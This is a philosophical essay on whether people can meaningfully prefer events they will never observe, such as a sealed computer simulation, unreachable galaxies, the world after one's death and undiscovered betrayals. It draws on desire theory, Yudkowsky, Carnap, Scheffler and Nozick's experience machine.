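# Preferences about simulations and other events that the agent will never observe

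## Caring about an event and learning about it

People have many preferences about events they will never observe. A donor wants a vaccination campaign to reach villages she will never visit, and a dying man wants his grandchildren to stay on speaking terms. Philosophers discuss such preferences mainly in the theory of well-being, where they disagree about whether an event can improve someone's life without affecting her experience. Decision theorists encounter them whenever a chooser does not learn an outcome of her choice. Computer simulations are an unusually clear example, since a machine could in principle contain a long series of events that nobody outside sees and that leave no record.

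The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a preference as an agent's evaluation of one item relative to another, where the agent may be one person or a group. Most philosophers take the items to be propositions, or descriptions of how things might be. For example, someone who prefers tea to coffee prefers that she drink tea rather than coffee. Likewise, someone with a preference about a simulation compares two ways its contents could turn out.

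### What a simulation is

A computation is a process in which a physical system passes through a series of states according to a rule, where the states stand for something, usually numbers. A clerk moving beads on an abacus performs a computation, and so does a chip switching voltages. A simulation is a computation whose states stand for the successive conditions of something else. A weather simulation stores temperature, pressure and wind for thousands of points on a map, uses equations to calculate their values a few minutes later, and repeats. To simulate a human being, which nobody can do at present, a computer would have to store the condition of a brain, a body and enough of their surroundings, and update all of it moment by moment as the real things would change.

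A program stored on a disc only describes a simulated day. The day takes place, if at all, when a physical process carries out the program's steps, which makes it an instantiated computation. Philosophers dispute whether a simulated person would feel anything, since a simulation can lack properties of what it simulates, just as simulated rain doesn't make anyone wet. Chalmers takes a relatively favorable view in *The Simulation Hypothesis*. He holds that if we ourselves are living in a lifelong computer simulation, the objects around us are real and a good life is still possible.

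### The button

Suppose that a computer in a locked room is about to simulate one person through one day, from waking until midnight. The day will be painful throughout unless you press a button, which takes ten dollars from your bank account and gives the simulated person a contented day instead. The simulation stops at midnight either way, so the button doesn't change how long the day lasts. Afterwards the computer erases itself. You have good reason to believe all of this when you choose. Before the simulated day begins, a drug removes your memory of the choice and everything you knew about the simulation. Your bank balance varies enough that you could never tell from it whether you pressed the button.

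This is the sealed simulation, whose contents you can influence beforehand but will never learn about. Its conditions are meant to rule out the ordinary reasons for pressing. The simulated person cannot thank you later, nobody will think better of you, and you will feel neither pride nor guilt afterwards.

A person may still have one ordinary reason to press the button. She can feel pleased with herself for the few minutes before she takes the drug, and perhaps those minutes are worth ten dollars to her. Giving the drug sooner shortens the interval, but anyone who chooses for a reason has it in mind while choosing, and that thought may be pleasant. So the fact that she presses the button does not show that she does it for the simulated person's sake.

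### Event, belief, learning, feeling

Someone who presses the button might want the simulated day to be contented, to believe that it was, to find out that it was, or to have the pleasant feeling that goes with any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) contains an everyday version of this problem. Nora wants tea, and there is a fact about whether she would have what she wants if she merely possessed a cup of tea without drinking it, or if she drank one many years from now. This is a reason to say that her desire is for a particular state of affairs, namely that she drink some tea soon.

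The event is what happens in the machine. Your belief is what you think happens there, and it may be false. You learn of the event only if your belief is true and you hold it because evidence of what happened has reached you. A lucky guess therefore does not count as learning in this sense, and neither does a confident forecast, even one well founded enough to be knowledge. When you press a reliable button, you may know what is going to happen, but no evidence has yet reached you from the machine. Your feeling is any pleasure, relief or distress you have about the matter. In slightly different versions of the story, some of these four can occur without the others.

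| What happens | The simulated day | Your belief afterwards | Do you learn of the day? | Your feeling afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You press, and all goes as described | contented | none | no | none |
| You press and keep your memory, but a wire is loose | painful | it was contented | no | pleased |
| You press and keep your memory, and a technician wrongly reports a failure | contented | it was painful | no | distressed |
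| You press, keep your memory and read an accurate log | contented | it was contented | yes | pleased, or oddly flat |

Philosophers often use the idea of direction of fit to explain the difference between an event and the belief that it happened. A belief is correct when it matches the world, while a desire is satisfied when the world matches it. If you want the day to go well and a technician persuades you that it did, he has changed your belief but done nothing to satisfy your desire.

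Forrester (2023), in *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism*, asks whether a person must know that she got what she wanted in order to benefit from it. His main example is an author under a repressive regime who wants nothing more than to have his manuscript published and read. A confidant smuggles it abroad and publishes it, and readers admire it, but the author never finds out. Forrester also imagines two people. One has everything she desires but believes, on excellent but misleading evidence, that she has none of it. The other has none of what she desires but believes that she has it all. Forrester thinks that neither is well off, and he concludes that a benefit requires both the event and conscious awareness of it at the time. Even if that conclusion is wrong, the cases show that an event and the belief that it happened can vary independently.

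Someone who wants an event can also want to hear about it. Forrester imagines an offer of one dollar to forget that all of one's desires have come true. He argues that anyone who thinks awareness adds nothing to well-being should gladly take the dollar, which he finds the wrong result. Another explanation for turning the dollar down is that people typically also want to know that they have got what they wanted, and forgetting would frustrate only this second desire. Forrester considers this explanation and rejects it. Either way, an experimenter who wants to measure concern for the event has to separate the two desires, for instance by setting one price for the button and another for an honest report. A person could coherently pay for the button and decline a free report, though this would be unusual.

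### Two meanings of "satisfaction"

The word "satisfaction" can mean either that a preferred event happens or that someone feels gratified, and confusing the two meanings causes a good deal of misunderstanding. Feinberg (1978), in *Psychological Egoism*, reserved "fulfillment" for getting what one was after and "satisfaction" for pleasant feelings of gratification, and he observed that the first often comes without the second. Later writers tend to use "satisfaction" for the first. In economics and most of the philosophy, *preference satisfaction* means only that the preferred state of affairs obtains, while *felt satisfaction* is the gratification. Heathwood (2016), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, gives the standard rule that the desired state of affairs has to occur, but the person need not know about it or feel anything. If you press the button and the machine works, your preference for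 the contented day is satisfied in this sense, even though you don't know at the time that the machine exists.

Feinberg needed the distinction for an argument about motives. In a possibly apocryphal story, Abraham Lincoln stops his coach to pull some piglets out of a slough while the sow squeals on the bank, then tells his companion that he did it purely for his own peace of mind. Feinberg replies that the rescue could not have given Lincoln peace of mind unless he already cared what happened to the pigs. The pleasure that follows an act does not show that pleasure was its purpose. In an example Feinberg takes from William James, an ocean liner burns coal as it crosses the Atlantic, but it does not make the trip in order to burn coal.

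The reply works against the inference, but it proves less about Lincoln than Feinberg suggests, because a squealing animal can distress a man who doesn't care about its welfare. Feinberg concedes that a cynic who says we constantly deceive ourselves about our motives has made no logical mistake and merely lacks evidence. The sealed simulation is a harder case for the cynic, because Lincoln would have remembered the sow, whereas you will forget everything by tomorrow whichever way you choose. The cynic can explain your giving up the ten dollars only by the peace of mind it brings in the few minutes before the drug.

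An agent can want something for its own sake or for what it leads to. Something has *final value* if it is valuable for its own sake, and *instrumental value* if it is useful for getting something else. Heathwood illustrates a merely instrumental desire with a skier who wants snow in the mountains only because she has a trip planned. The snow falls after she has had to cancel, and intuitively it does her no good. Many desires are of both kinds. A father wants his child to do well for the child's sake and also, as the Encyclopedia's entry on desire notes, because he would otherwise lose sleep.

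Erasing the machine and the memory removes nearly everything the contented day could lead to for you, so if you still want that day to happen, you presumably want it for its own sake. But people also want things because they are instances of something else they value. For example, someone might hold back from shouting at a noisy reveller because holding back is a way of being civil. Similarly, you could press the button because pressing it is kind and you want to be kind. Your preference would then be partly about your own conduct, which you observe, at least until the drug takes effect.

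### How unobserved is unobserved?

An agent will eventually observe some of the events it hasn't observed yet. For example, if the result of your medical test is in an envelope, you care about the result partly because you are going to open the envelope. Preferences like this are common and raise no special difficulty.

Other events are ones that somebody could observe but the agent never will. The smuggled manuscript is an example. Many foreign readers knew of its success, and a traveller might have told the author, but none did. When people choose, they can only estimate whether they will never find out, because that depends on the whole future. If you suspect that the drug might fail, or that the laboratory keeps a secret copy of the log, the small chance of finding out might explain why you would make a small payment. Any real experiment with unobserved outcomes has this problem, since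 its participants have to believe the experimenter.

Some preferences concern events that nobody could observe. Forrester borrows an example from the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a man wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime. The number is either prime or not, but nobody will ever count the atoms. A claim that nobody could observe something must specify the kind of impossibility, because an observation that present instruments can't make may be physically possible, and one that is physically impossible may still be logically possible.

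The sealed simulation can be built to either of the last two specifications. If the locked room has a monitor that nobody switches on, someone could have watched. If the machine has no outputs and encrypts its contents under a key that nobody holds, then for practical purposes no outsider could watch, although a being with unlimited powers of measurement might still reconstruct something from the machine's heat. If the simulated person has experiences, that person is an observer, and the event is hidden only from everyone else. Kagan's atoms have no such inhabitant, and for that reason someone might care about the simulated day but not about the atoms.

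### Three questions

Can an agent have a preference about an event it will never observe, or is every apparent case really a preference about beliefs or feelings? The answer depends in part on what a desire is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the most widely held theory is that to desire something is to be disposed to do whatever you believe is likely to bring it about. By that standard, being ready to press the button is enough. On a rival theory, to desire something is to be disposed to take pleasure in its seeming to be so. You can have that disposition even if nothing ever triggers it, so this theory also allows desires about the sealed simulation. *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?* (Heathwood, 2019) distinguishes wanting something in a merely behavioural sense, which is being disposed for whatever reason to try to get it, from wanting it in a more robust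 sense, which requires being genuinely attracted to it. Someone who presses the button because an experimenter seems to expect it wants the contented day only in the behavioural sense.

Calling an agent's preference rational may mean only that it is consistent with her other preferences. Choice theory tests for rationality in this sense, using an expected-utility calculation in the case of the button. Calling it rational may also mean that the preference is for something worth wanting, which consistency does not settle. John Rawls imagined a brilliant and fully informed person whose overriding desire is to count blades of grass. Her preferences may be consistent, but readers still disagree about whether she is making a mistake.

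The remaining question is whether satisfying the preference is good for the agent, which is narrower than whether it is good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* gives the example of a gift to a development charity, which may be morally good, and may have good effects for the people it reaches, without necessarily being good for the giver. On the simplest desire theory of well-being, the contented day benefits you because you wanted it and it happened. Derek Parfit thought this implausible for a similar case, in which you meet a sick stranger on a train, want him to recover, and never hear that he did. Economists often write as though satisfying a person's preferences and making her better off were the same thing. Hausman and McPherson (2009), in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare Economics*, object that people's preferences are not always self-interested. Hausman (2012),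 in *Preference Satisfaction and Welfare*, goes further and denies that satisfying even informed and rational preferences constitutes well-being.

If they are right, a person can have the preference, hold it rationally and gain nothing when it is satisfied. Experiments in which people pay for outcomes they will never hear about can therefore help show whether such preferences exist, but they provide little evidence about whether satisfying them benefits the people who have them. A woman who gives up ten dollars for the contented day may be quite sure that the day will do nothing for her.

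## Thought experiments about events that cannot be observed

Someone who presses the button has to believe that the simulated day will happen, even though she can never check. If that belief is unreasonable, she has little reason to give up ten dollars, however much she cares about simulated people.

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, defends beliefs about things that cannot be observed with an example from cosmology. He imagines sending a photon toward one of the great voids between clusters of galaxies, where he expects it to hit nothing. He can't catch up with it, because it moves at the speed of light. If the expansion of the universe is accelerating, there will also come a time after which nothing that happens to the photon could affect him. Yudkowsky thinks it is silly to suppose that the photon stops existing at that moment, because its disappearance would violate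 the conservation of energy and the timing would have to depend on his location.

Yudkowsky then asks why this doesn't permit belief in any invisible thing one likes. Occam's razor, the rule against positing more entities than necessary, might seem to forbid even the photon. He recalls reading that people once used the razor to argue against the proposal that the Milky Way consists of billions of stars, though he could not find the source. Read that way, the razor would favor a universe that extends no farther than we can see with telescopes.

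### Why unseen galaxies cost nothing

Two mathematical versions of Occam's razor, Solomonoff induction and minimum message length, measure a theory's simplicity by the length of its shortest description. There are 2^100 possible messages of 100 bits. Someone who spreads her confidence evenly over them gives each a probability of 2^-100 before seeing any evidence, and she needs roughly 100 bits of evidence to raise one of them to even odds. A theory that takes L bits to state starts with a weight proportional to 2^-L. L covers the theory's laws and doesn't grow with the amount of matter that obeys them. A program that simulates a billion galaxies needs more memory than one that simulates a single galaxy, but hardly any more instructions.

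A theory could add to the known laws of physics a clause stating that photons vanish once they can no longer affect us. If we give shorter descriptions more weight, a clause of k bits makes this theory 2^k times less probable at the outset than the known laws alone. Even a twenty-bit clause makes it about a million times less probable. Both theories predict exactly the same observations, so no evidence can change these odds. The case for believing that the photons still exist therefore depends on that initial weighting, and no experiment could refute someone who rejects it.

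Some of Yudkowsky's readers doubted that laws can be separated so neatly from matter. One objected that a simulator needs the particles' starting positions as well as the laws, so the description must include them. Another replied that starting data do count toward the description's length, but the memory needed to run the program does not. Yudkowsky himself makes a similar exception for theories whose predictions depend on exactly where every particle began. None of this supports the hypothesis that the photon vanishes, because that hypothesis still needs an extra law.

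Yudkowsky first concluded that we believe in the photon because its survival is the simpler hypothesis, but he then revised this. He argues that we assign probability to the general laws, which physicists have tested on a vast number of observations. The photon's survival follows logically from those laws, so anyone who accepts them has already accepted it. He calls this belief in the *implied invisible*. Believing that a monster swallowed this one photon, or believing for no reason that it struck a speck of dust, adds a claim about a particular unseen event. He calls this belief in the *additional invisible*. His rule is to leave the probability of additional invisibles unchanged, though he admits that exotic cases, such as threats about events that nobody could verify, break the rule in theory.

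The sealed computer's operation is an implied invisible. Your confidence that it will carry out its program comes from what engineers know about chips and from whatever you saw of the machine. You can't be as confident about whether the simulated person feels anything, because no comparably tested law connects computation with experience.

One reader remarked that your evidence for the photon includes your memory of sending it, so if you lost that memory, you should stop believing in that photon. In the sealed simulation thought experiment, the drug erases your memory of the machine. By the next morning you have no reason to believe the machine exists, but you had good reason to believe it when you chose.

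### A colony that cannot reply

Yudkowsky used a second case to explain why anyone would need to think about implied invisibles. A spaceship is about to leave for a distant supercluster at nearly the speed of light. By the time it arrives and its passengers found a colony, the universe will have expanded too much for any message from them to reach home. Yudkowsky asks whether the colony is worth a purely altruistic effort, for the sake of the people who will live happily there.

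We could affect a place that can never affect us, and *The Edges of Our Universe* (Ord, 2021) explains the physics. A light signal sent today can eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away, but it will never reach farther ones because the space in between grows too quickly. Ord calls the region within this limit the affectable universe. It contains less than 5 percent of the galaxies we can currently observe.

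A reply has to cross the same gap again, starting later. Ord measures distance on a grid that stretches along with space, and on that grid the outward and return journeys together can't exceed 16.5 billion light years. So a signal sent today can bring a reply only from places within half that distance, about 8.25 billion light years. A sphere with half the radius has an eighth of the volume, so nobody could answer from the other seven-eighths of the space we could in principle reach. This assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating, as the standard cosmological model implies, and Ord notes some evidence against that model.

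Events we will never observe are also happening in places we have photographed. According to the encyclopedia article *The Expanding Universe* (2025), most of the galaxies in images such as the Hubble Deep Field are already so far away that we will never see them as they are today. The images show light that left them long ago. Few people have any preference about what is going on there now. Ord finds it unclear why anyone would care whether a remote event is happening now or happened a million years ago, but easy to see why we would care about the region we can affect. Somebody does need a preference about the spaceship, because they have to decide whether to launch it.

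The sponsors of the colony will never hear from it, but they may think of it with satisfaction for the rest of their lives. They may also hope that the colonists will honor them. Either motive could explain their effort even if they don't care whether the colonists are happy.

In a comment below the essay, a reader imagines a person in a black box that will torture its occupant for fifty years and then automatically destroy all the evidence. The reader cannot interact with the prisoner or with the departed photon, yet he assigns the box "a distinct negative value" and calls this one of his stronger drives. His preference does not depend on distance, since the box could be in the next room.

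The box case differs from the sealed simulation in two ways. The prisoner is an ordinary human being, so there is no doubt that he can suffer. You also imagine filling the box yourself, so your aversion may be partly to being a torturer. To remove that second difference, suppose that a stranger built and filled the box and that you can stop the torture for ten dollars.

### Existence relative to an observer

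Another reader argued that existence is a relation between two or more things, not a property that a thing has by itself. On this view, the photon ceases to exist relative to Yudkowsky when it can no longer interact with him, and whether it exists relative to anything else is "undefined—and utterly irrelevant." By the same reasoning, the colony would not exist relative to the people who had paid for it, so they would have nothing to care about.

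The logical positivists, a group of philosophers active between the world wars, held that a statement about the world means something only if it is suitably connected to possible observations. On this view, if no observation could bear on whether the colony thrives, the statement that it thrives would seem meaningless, and nobody could want it to be true.

In *Testability and Meaning*, the leading positivist Rudolf Carnap discusses the statement that the stars would keep to their courses if every mind disappeared from the universe. C. I. Lewis and Moritz Schlick had said that nobody could verify it. Carnap agrees that nobody could verify it completely, but he argues that astronomers have already confirmed it to a high degree. They have tested the laws of celestial mechanics many times, and they can use those laws and the planets' present positions to calculate where the planets will be in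 a million years. The laws don't depend on whether anything is alive, so the calculation is just as well supported for a lifeless universe as for an inhabited one.

Carnap holds that a statement about an unobserved event is meaningful if confirmable laws connect that event closely enough with events we have observed. This is close to Yudkowsky's idea of an implied invisible. A stricter positivist could insist on complete verification, but she would then have to give up the laws of science too, since they cover an unlimited number of cases. Carnap regards such restrictions as inconvenient for science rather than false.

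In *The Fabric of Real Things*, Yudkowsky considers the claim that on March 22, 2003 the particles at the center of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever be able to test this claim, but it is plainly false, so it must be meaningful. He suggests that we can talk about anything we can reach by tracing causes and effects forward or backward. For example, you can refer to the ship after it crosses the horizon because you saw the shipyard that built it. Similarly, you can refer to the simulated day because your button helps to cause it.

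A defender of the claim that existence is relative can answer these points by saying that he is using the word "exist" in his own way, but then it is doubtful that anything follows about what to do. One reader asked whether a passenger on the spaceship ought to worry that the Earth will vanish during the journey. Interaction fails in both directions, so the Earth would cease to exist relative to the colonists, just as they would cease to exist relative to us. We would carry on exactly as before, and the colonists would be no less happy, so ceasing to exist relative to someone is evidently not a misfortune.

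The relation also holds when the choice is made. As another reader put it, the colony lies in the future light cone of your current self (the region that a signal from you could reach), although no signal from the colony could reach any future version of you. Anyone deciding whether to launch the ship can still affect the colonists. The objector could drop the claim about existence and say only that he doesn't care about things that can't affect him. That is his own preference, and physics doesn't require anyone else to share it.

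### Thirty days after your death

The world after one's own death is the most familiar example of something one will never observe. In his lectures *The Afterlife* (2012), later published as *Death and the Afterlife*, Scheffler uses "the afterlife" to mean only that other people go on living after one's own death. He asks his audience to suppose that they will live out a normal life span, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He predicts that few of us would shrug and say that it doesn't matter because we won't be there. If he is right, something we could not experience matters to us. Scheffler notes that this agrees with the conclusion Robert Nozick drew from the experience machine, an imaginary device that provides any experiences one likes.

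Someone might object that we mind only the distress we feel now, while we think about the asteroid. Scheffler replies, much as Feinberg did about Lincoln and the pigs, that we would have nothing to be distressed about if the later event didn't matter to us. But a thought can upset us the way a horror film does, even if the event itself doesn't matter to us.

A choice between two offers would distinguish the explanations. In the first, engineers divert the asteroid, but you go on believing that it will strike. In the second, the asteroid strikes, but you live out your life believing that the engineers have diverted it. A person who minds only her own distress should take the second offer, because the first brings years of dread. Taking the first means accepting that dread so that other people can live.

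Scheffler also considers what people would go on doing. He thinks cancer research would lose much of its appeal, because a cure may be a long way off and its value lies in helping many people over a long time. Yet researchers today willingly work on cancer knowing that the main benefits will probably come after they are dead. Since the prospect of their own deaths doesn't discourage them as the prospect of everyone else's would, he concludes that in some significant respects the survival of other people matters more to us than our own.

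Scheffler grants that it is irrational to pursue a goal that nobody can reach, but says the surprising fact is that people ordinarily adopt goals they don't expect anyone to reach in their lifetimes. This is the best evidence in the lectures because it concerns how people already behave, but it is mixed, since salaries, colleagues and an interest in the problem also give researchers reasons to work.

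Critics have questioned how far the loss of motivation would spread. Harry Frankfurt, who commented on the lectures, thought that people would go on valuing whatever they value for its own sake. He may be right about music or philosophy, but it doesn't follow that anyone would be indifferent to the asteroid. In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, Mark Johnston finds the demoralization understandable apart from how people feel about their own deaths.

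Part of the concern Scheffler describes is about oneself. He suggests that the future seems less alien if friends who remember us will outlive us, more like a party we had to leave early. Being remembered after death is not something we experience, so wanting it supports his conclusion that we care about more than our experiences. But nobody in the sealed simulation knows that we exist. A person could dread the asteroid for the sake of her children and her place in their memories, and feel nothing about a stranger's day in the simulation.

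### The charge of idleness

A different objection grants that unobserved events are real but holds that preferences about them are pointless. One of Yudkowsky's readers proposed a "preferred action principle," which rejects as useless, though not necessarily false, any model of reality in which all actions are equally good. In the spaceship case, this principle makes the colony irrelevant only if the sponsors don't care about the colonists. The sponsors' own lives go the same way whether the ship survives or vanishes, but if they care about the colonists, they should pay for a ship that will survive and not for one that will vanish.

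Others find it silly to have a preference when nothing perceptible depends on it. But in the case of the box, fifty years of pain depend on it, and the prisoner perceives that pain. Their objection must be that the chooser won't perceive it, which amounts to saying that only her own experiences should matter to her.

Scheffler defends our attitudes to the afterlife against the charge that they are silly or irrational. He argues that if someone makes no error of reasoning and relies on no false belief, it is hard to see what the criticism could be, though he doesn't claim to have shown that the attitudes are rational. His defense would also apply to a man who wants the number of atoms in the universe to be prime, which many people would say is not worth wanting.

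A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay replies that you can't interact with your future self either, because you can influence her but she can't influence you. Hunger leads you to produce a future person who has eaten, much as compassion leads you to produce another person who feels better. If it were pointless to act for someone who can never act on you in return, it would be pointless to buy tomorrow's breakfast. The comparison is imperfect, because you expect to be the one who eats the breakfast. But it shows that the objector can't rely on the lack of interaction alone and also needs the claim about one's own experiences.

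A more practical version of the complaint is that people who never learn how their efforts turned out can't correct their mistakes. If the colony's sponsors chose a bad landing site, they won't hear about it, so they can't choose a better one next time. This is a good reason to expect less from each dollar spent on events one will never observe, and it may justify spending the money on events one can observe instead. But it affects only the chance of success, not how much success would matter.

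### Agreeing and being moved

People often agree that something out of sight is real but live as if it weren't. Almost anyone, if asked, will say that patients are in pain tonight in a hospital across the country, and then go back to dinner. After an hour on one of its wards, the same person might donate to the hospital. The visit may not have contradicted anything she believed, but it made the patients' pain vivid to her.

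Scheffler's account of valuing helps to describe the change. He says that valuing something normally involves believing that it is valuable, being liable to feel emotions about it, feeling that those emotions are deserved, and being disposed to treat facts about it as reasons for action. A person can have the belief without the rest. For example, someone might sincerely agree that the contented day would be better than the painful one and still not press the button.

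Her refusal would therefore be hard to interpret. She may not care, or she may care about people in general and have failed to imagine this person. The opposite mistake is also possible, since a vivid story about a simulated person's morning can move readers who have no good reason to think that a simulated person feels anything. How easily we can picture something is a poor guide to how real it is or how much it matters.

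### What an intuition is evidence of

A single clear exception would refute the claim that nobody can care about an event she will never observe. If you would pay ten dollars to stop the torture in the box, and you are right about why, you are an exception, but it is hard to be right about why. Scheffler concedes that his conjectures about how we would react may be unreliable and cannot be verified. He also uses "we" only for himself and whoever shares his attitudes. The reader who described the box reported only his own reaction.

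Stories about unobserved events have a further problem. When a story describes torture inside a box, nobody outside the box sees it, but the writer has to tell readers about it, and they picture it. Their verdict may come partly from distress at the picture. A writer can't fully avoid this, because describing a hidden event in some sense shows it to the audience. Asking people to pay real money would show whether they will give something up, but it wouldn't remove the picture from their minds.

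Comparing cases is more informative than judging one alone. The person choosing can observe neither the photon nor the prisoner in the box. Presumably almost nobody would pay a cent to keep a photon existing once it was out of reach, while many people would pay a good deal to stop the torture. The obvious explanation is that only the prisoner suffers. So these intuitions support concern for unobserved people much better than concern for unobserved events in general. A reader who doubts that a computation can feel pain can care a great deal about the prisoner in the box and not at all about the simulated day without inconsistency.

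## Arguments over whether only mental states have value

Someone who would pay to stop the torture in the box but not to keep a departed photon in existence might explain the difference by saying that only mental states have value. This could mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse but imply different answers about the button.

*Psychological egoism*, in the version that matters here, is the claim that a person can ultimately want only states of her own mind, such as pleasure or relief, and wants everything else as a means to them. The philosopher James Griffin coined the phrase *experience requirement* for the claim that nothing affects a person's well-being unless it affects her experience. *Mentalism* is the claim that only mental states, no matter whose they are, can be good or bad for their own sake.

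If psychological egoism is true, you can't want the simulated day to be contented for its own sake; you can only want the pleasant minutes before the drug takes effect. The experience requirement implies that the contented day won't make your own life go better, because nothing in the machine affects your experience. The requirement doesn't settle whether you can or should want that day anyway.

Mentalism gives you a reason to press the button if the simulated person has experiences, because that person's contentment is a mental state and is good whether or not anyone outside the simulation learns of it. If the simulated person feels nothing, a mentalist has no reason to prefer one day over the other and may as well keep the ten dollars.

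### Wanting something other than a feeling

Joseph Butler, an eighteenth-century bishop, argued that people could not be happy unless they wanted things other than happiness. In a sentence Heathwood quotes from the *Fifteen Sermons*, Butler says that happiness consists in an appetite or affection enjoying its object, so the idea of pursuing one's own interest "necessarily presupposes particular passions or appetites." A chess player, for example, is delighted to win only because she wanted to win. Someone who wanted only her own happiness would therefore have very little to be happy about. Feinberg's answer to the story of Lincoln and the piglets applies the same reasoning to peace of mind.

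An egoist can reply that many pleasures need no earlier desire. A warm bath can please someone who wasn't hoping for one, and afterwards she may want another only for the feeling. Perhaps people discover in the same way that kindness is pleasant, and then practise it for the pleasure. Butler's argument can't rule this out for any particular act of kindness. But the egoist's claim covers every desire, so it is false if even one chess player wants to win for the sake of winning.

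Even if the chess player learned to want victories because they once brought her praise, as the egoist might say, we can't infer from this what she wants now. For example, a child who first shared her sweets to please her mother may later share them when her mother is out.

### Beauty that nobody sees

Mentalists hold that even if people can want things beyond their own minds, the only such things worth wanting for their own sake are others' mental states. As a counterexample, G. E. Moore imagined two worlds that nobody ever sees or could see, one extremely beautiful and the other extremely ugly. He thought it better that the beautiful world exist. Henry Sidgwick, by contrast, held that it is not reasonable to aim at beauty apart from anyone's contemplation of it.

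A mentalist can object that Moore's readers are responding to the pleasure of picturing the beautiful world. The prisoner in the box would be in pain even if no reader pictured him, but it isn't obvious what reason readers have to prefer the beautiful world apart from the pleasure of picturing it.

Another position lies between Moore's and Sidgwick's. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* adopts Moore's principle that a thing's value can't depend on its relations to other things. By this principle, if a mountain is worthless when nobody is looking at it, it is still worthless when a visitor arrives. Any value her visit adds must belong to the whole made up of the mountain and her enjoyment of it. Philosophers call this whole an organic unity because its value is not just the sum of the values of its parts.

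Forrester applies the idea to well-being, but it also applies to beauty. Someone who accepts it can agree with Sidgwick that the unseen world has no value and still reject mentalism, because a real mountain is part of the valuable whole. If a man has an indistinguishable hallucination of the visitor's view, a mentalist has to say that his experience is worth as much as hers.

In Richard Routley's "last man" example, the only surviving human destroys every living thing he can shortly before he dies. Routley expects us to think this is wrong. A mentalist can agree about the animals, which suffer or lose the pleasant lives they would have had. The example therefore counts against mentalism only if there are no animals and the man destroys, say, a forest.

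The mentalist's best reply is that we are judging the man's character. Anyone who burns down a forest for no reason is destructive, and we have good grounds for disliking that trait because it usually hurts somebody. We can test this explanation by imagining that the man is already dead and lightning burns the forest. If the loss still seems bad, his character can't be the reason. But the intuition is weaker in this version, so a mentalist can deny it more easily.

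This disagreement matters for the sealed simulation only if nobody is inside. A mentalist and a follower of Moore can both prefer the contented day to the painful one, but only the follower of Moore could care how an uninhabited simulated landscape turns out.

### The experience machine

Robert Nozick's experience machine is the best-known argument against the view that a person's well-being depends only on her experiences. You would float in a tank with electrodes attached to your brain, and the machine would give you any experiences you wanted for the rest of your life, such as writing a great novel or making a friend. Once inside, you would believe that everything was real. Nozick was confident that most people would refuse to plug in.

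*The Experience Machine and the Experience Requirement* (Hawkins, 2016) sets out the argument that readers usually draw from the experience machine thought experiment. If only experiences mattered to well-being, most people would want to plug in, because the machine offers the best experiences available. Most people don't want to, so something else must matter as well.

The argument doesn't depend on which experiences are good. Griffin pointed out that Sigmund Freud, in his final illness, refused painkillers because they dulled his thinking. His choice is a problem for the view that only pleasure is good for us. But thinking is an experience too, and the machine could supply the experience of thinking clearly.

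Hawkins knew of no rigorous test of whether most people would refuse. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard told students to imagine they were already in such a machine, they were divided over whether to leave. More importantly, people may refuse for reasons unrelated to their own well-being. They may not trust the machine, or they may want to go on helping others, though Nozick tried to exclude this by stipulating that nobody else needs their help. Hawkins would refuse because she would never learn what happened to the people she loves, and an assurance that they would be all right would not comfort her much. She is fairly sure she would want to know even if knowing were not good for her.

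To use refusals as evidence about well-being, we would have to pick out the ones that people make for their own good. Hawkins observes that we can't do this without already having a theory of what a person's own good includes, which is the question at issue.

The refusals Hawkins sets aside are still evidence against psychological egoism. A mother who refuses because she wants to be with her children is turning down the feeling of being with them, which the machine would provide perfectly. An egoist can say that she is only avoiding the distress of deciding to leave them. This is less plausible than the similar explanation of the button, because her distress would end when the machine switched on, so she would be giving up decades of happiness to avoid a brief distress. Her answer isn't proof, since people do make shortsighted choices and she loses nothing by refusing an imaginary machine.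 Her answer is also better evidence about what people can want than about what is good for them.

Hawkins also corrects a common misreading by pointing out that someone can reject the view that only experiences matter and still think life in the machine is better than many real lives. They need only believe that it is not the best life. Her students suggest that a homeless orphan whose life is unlikely to improve might do well to plug in, and Nozick's allies can agree.

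Hawkins prefers a version of the thought experiment that involves no choice, which she adapts from the philosopher Roger Crisp. Molly has an excellent life and dies content at a hundred. Scientists put her twin, Polly, into an experience machine just after birth, and Polly has exactly the same experiences as Molly until she dies too. Neither twin decides whether to enter the machine, and we know that it worked, so distrust of the machine and concern for other people no longer affect our judgment. Anyone who thinks Molly had the better life believes that well-being depends on more than experience. The story won't persuade someone who finds the two lives equally good, but that person has to accept that a life in the machine can be as good for the person living it as a life outside.

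The comparison between the twins also leaves open what Polly lacks. If both twins want to visit Japan, Molly goes there, while Polly has Japan-like experiences in her tank. Polly's life may be worse because she never got to Japan, or because she is mistaken about where she has been. On the first explanation, it could be good for you to get what you want without ever finding out. On the second, the benefit comes from knowing the truth about your life. The comparison can't settle which explanation is right, because Polly lacks both the visit and the knowledge. Pressing the button would give you the event you want without the knowledge, so the first explanation might count the contented day as a benefit to you, but the second would not.

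### Betrayals that stay secret

Ordinary deception raises the same question as the experience machine. *Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* (Lukas 2010) discusses a businessman who believes that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him. His adulterous wife and his children actually hate him, and his colleagues ridicule him behind his back, but they all act so well that he never suspects, and his life is very pleasant. Lukas credits the example to Thomas Nagel, and Hawkins cites a similar one from Shelly Kagan, in which a man is deceived about his wife, his friends and his accomplishments. If the businessman would be better off with genuine love and respect, something he never experiences affects his well-being.

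A defender of the experience requirement can say that the wife wrongs her husband without harming him, and that our indignation at her distorts our judgment of his life. This reply doesn't cover a case that Lukas borrows from Feinberg. Judy spends thirty years building an institution, partly for the public good and partly for her own glory. A month before she dies it collapses, and she is disgraced. Her friends hide the news, so she dies without knowing. Even if the collapse was nobody's fault, it seems to be a misfortune for Judy.

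A better reply is that readers, who know what Judy doesn't, may be imagining how she would feel if she found out, even though the story says she never does.

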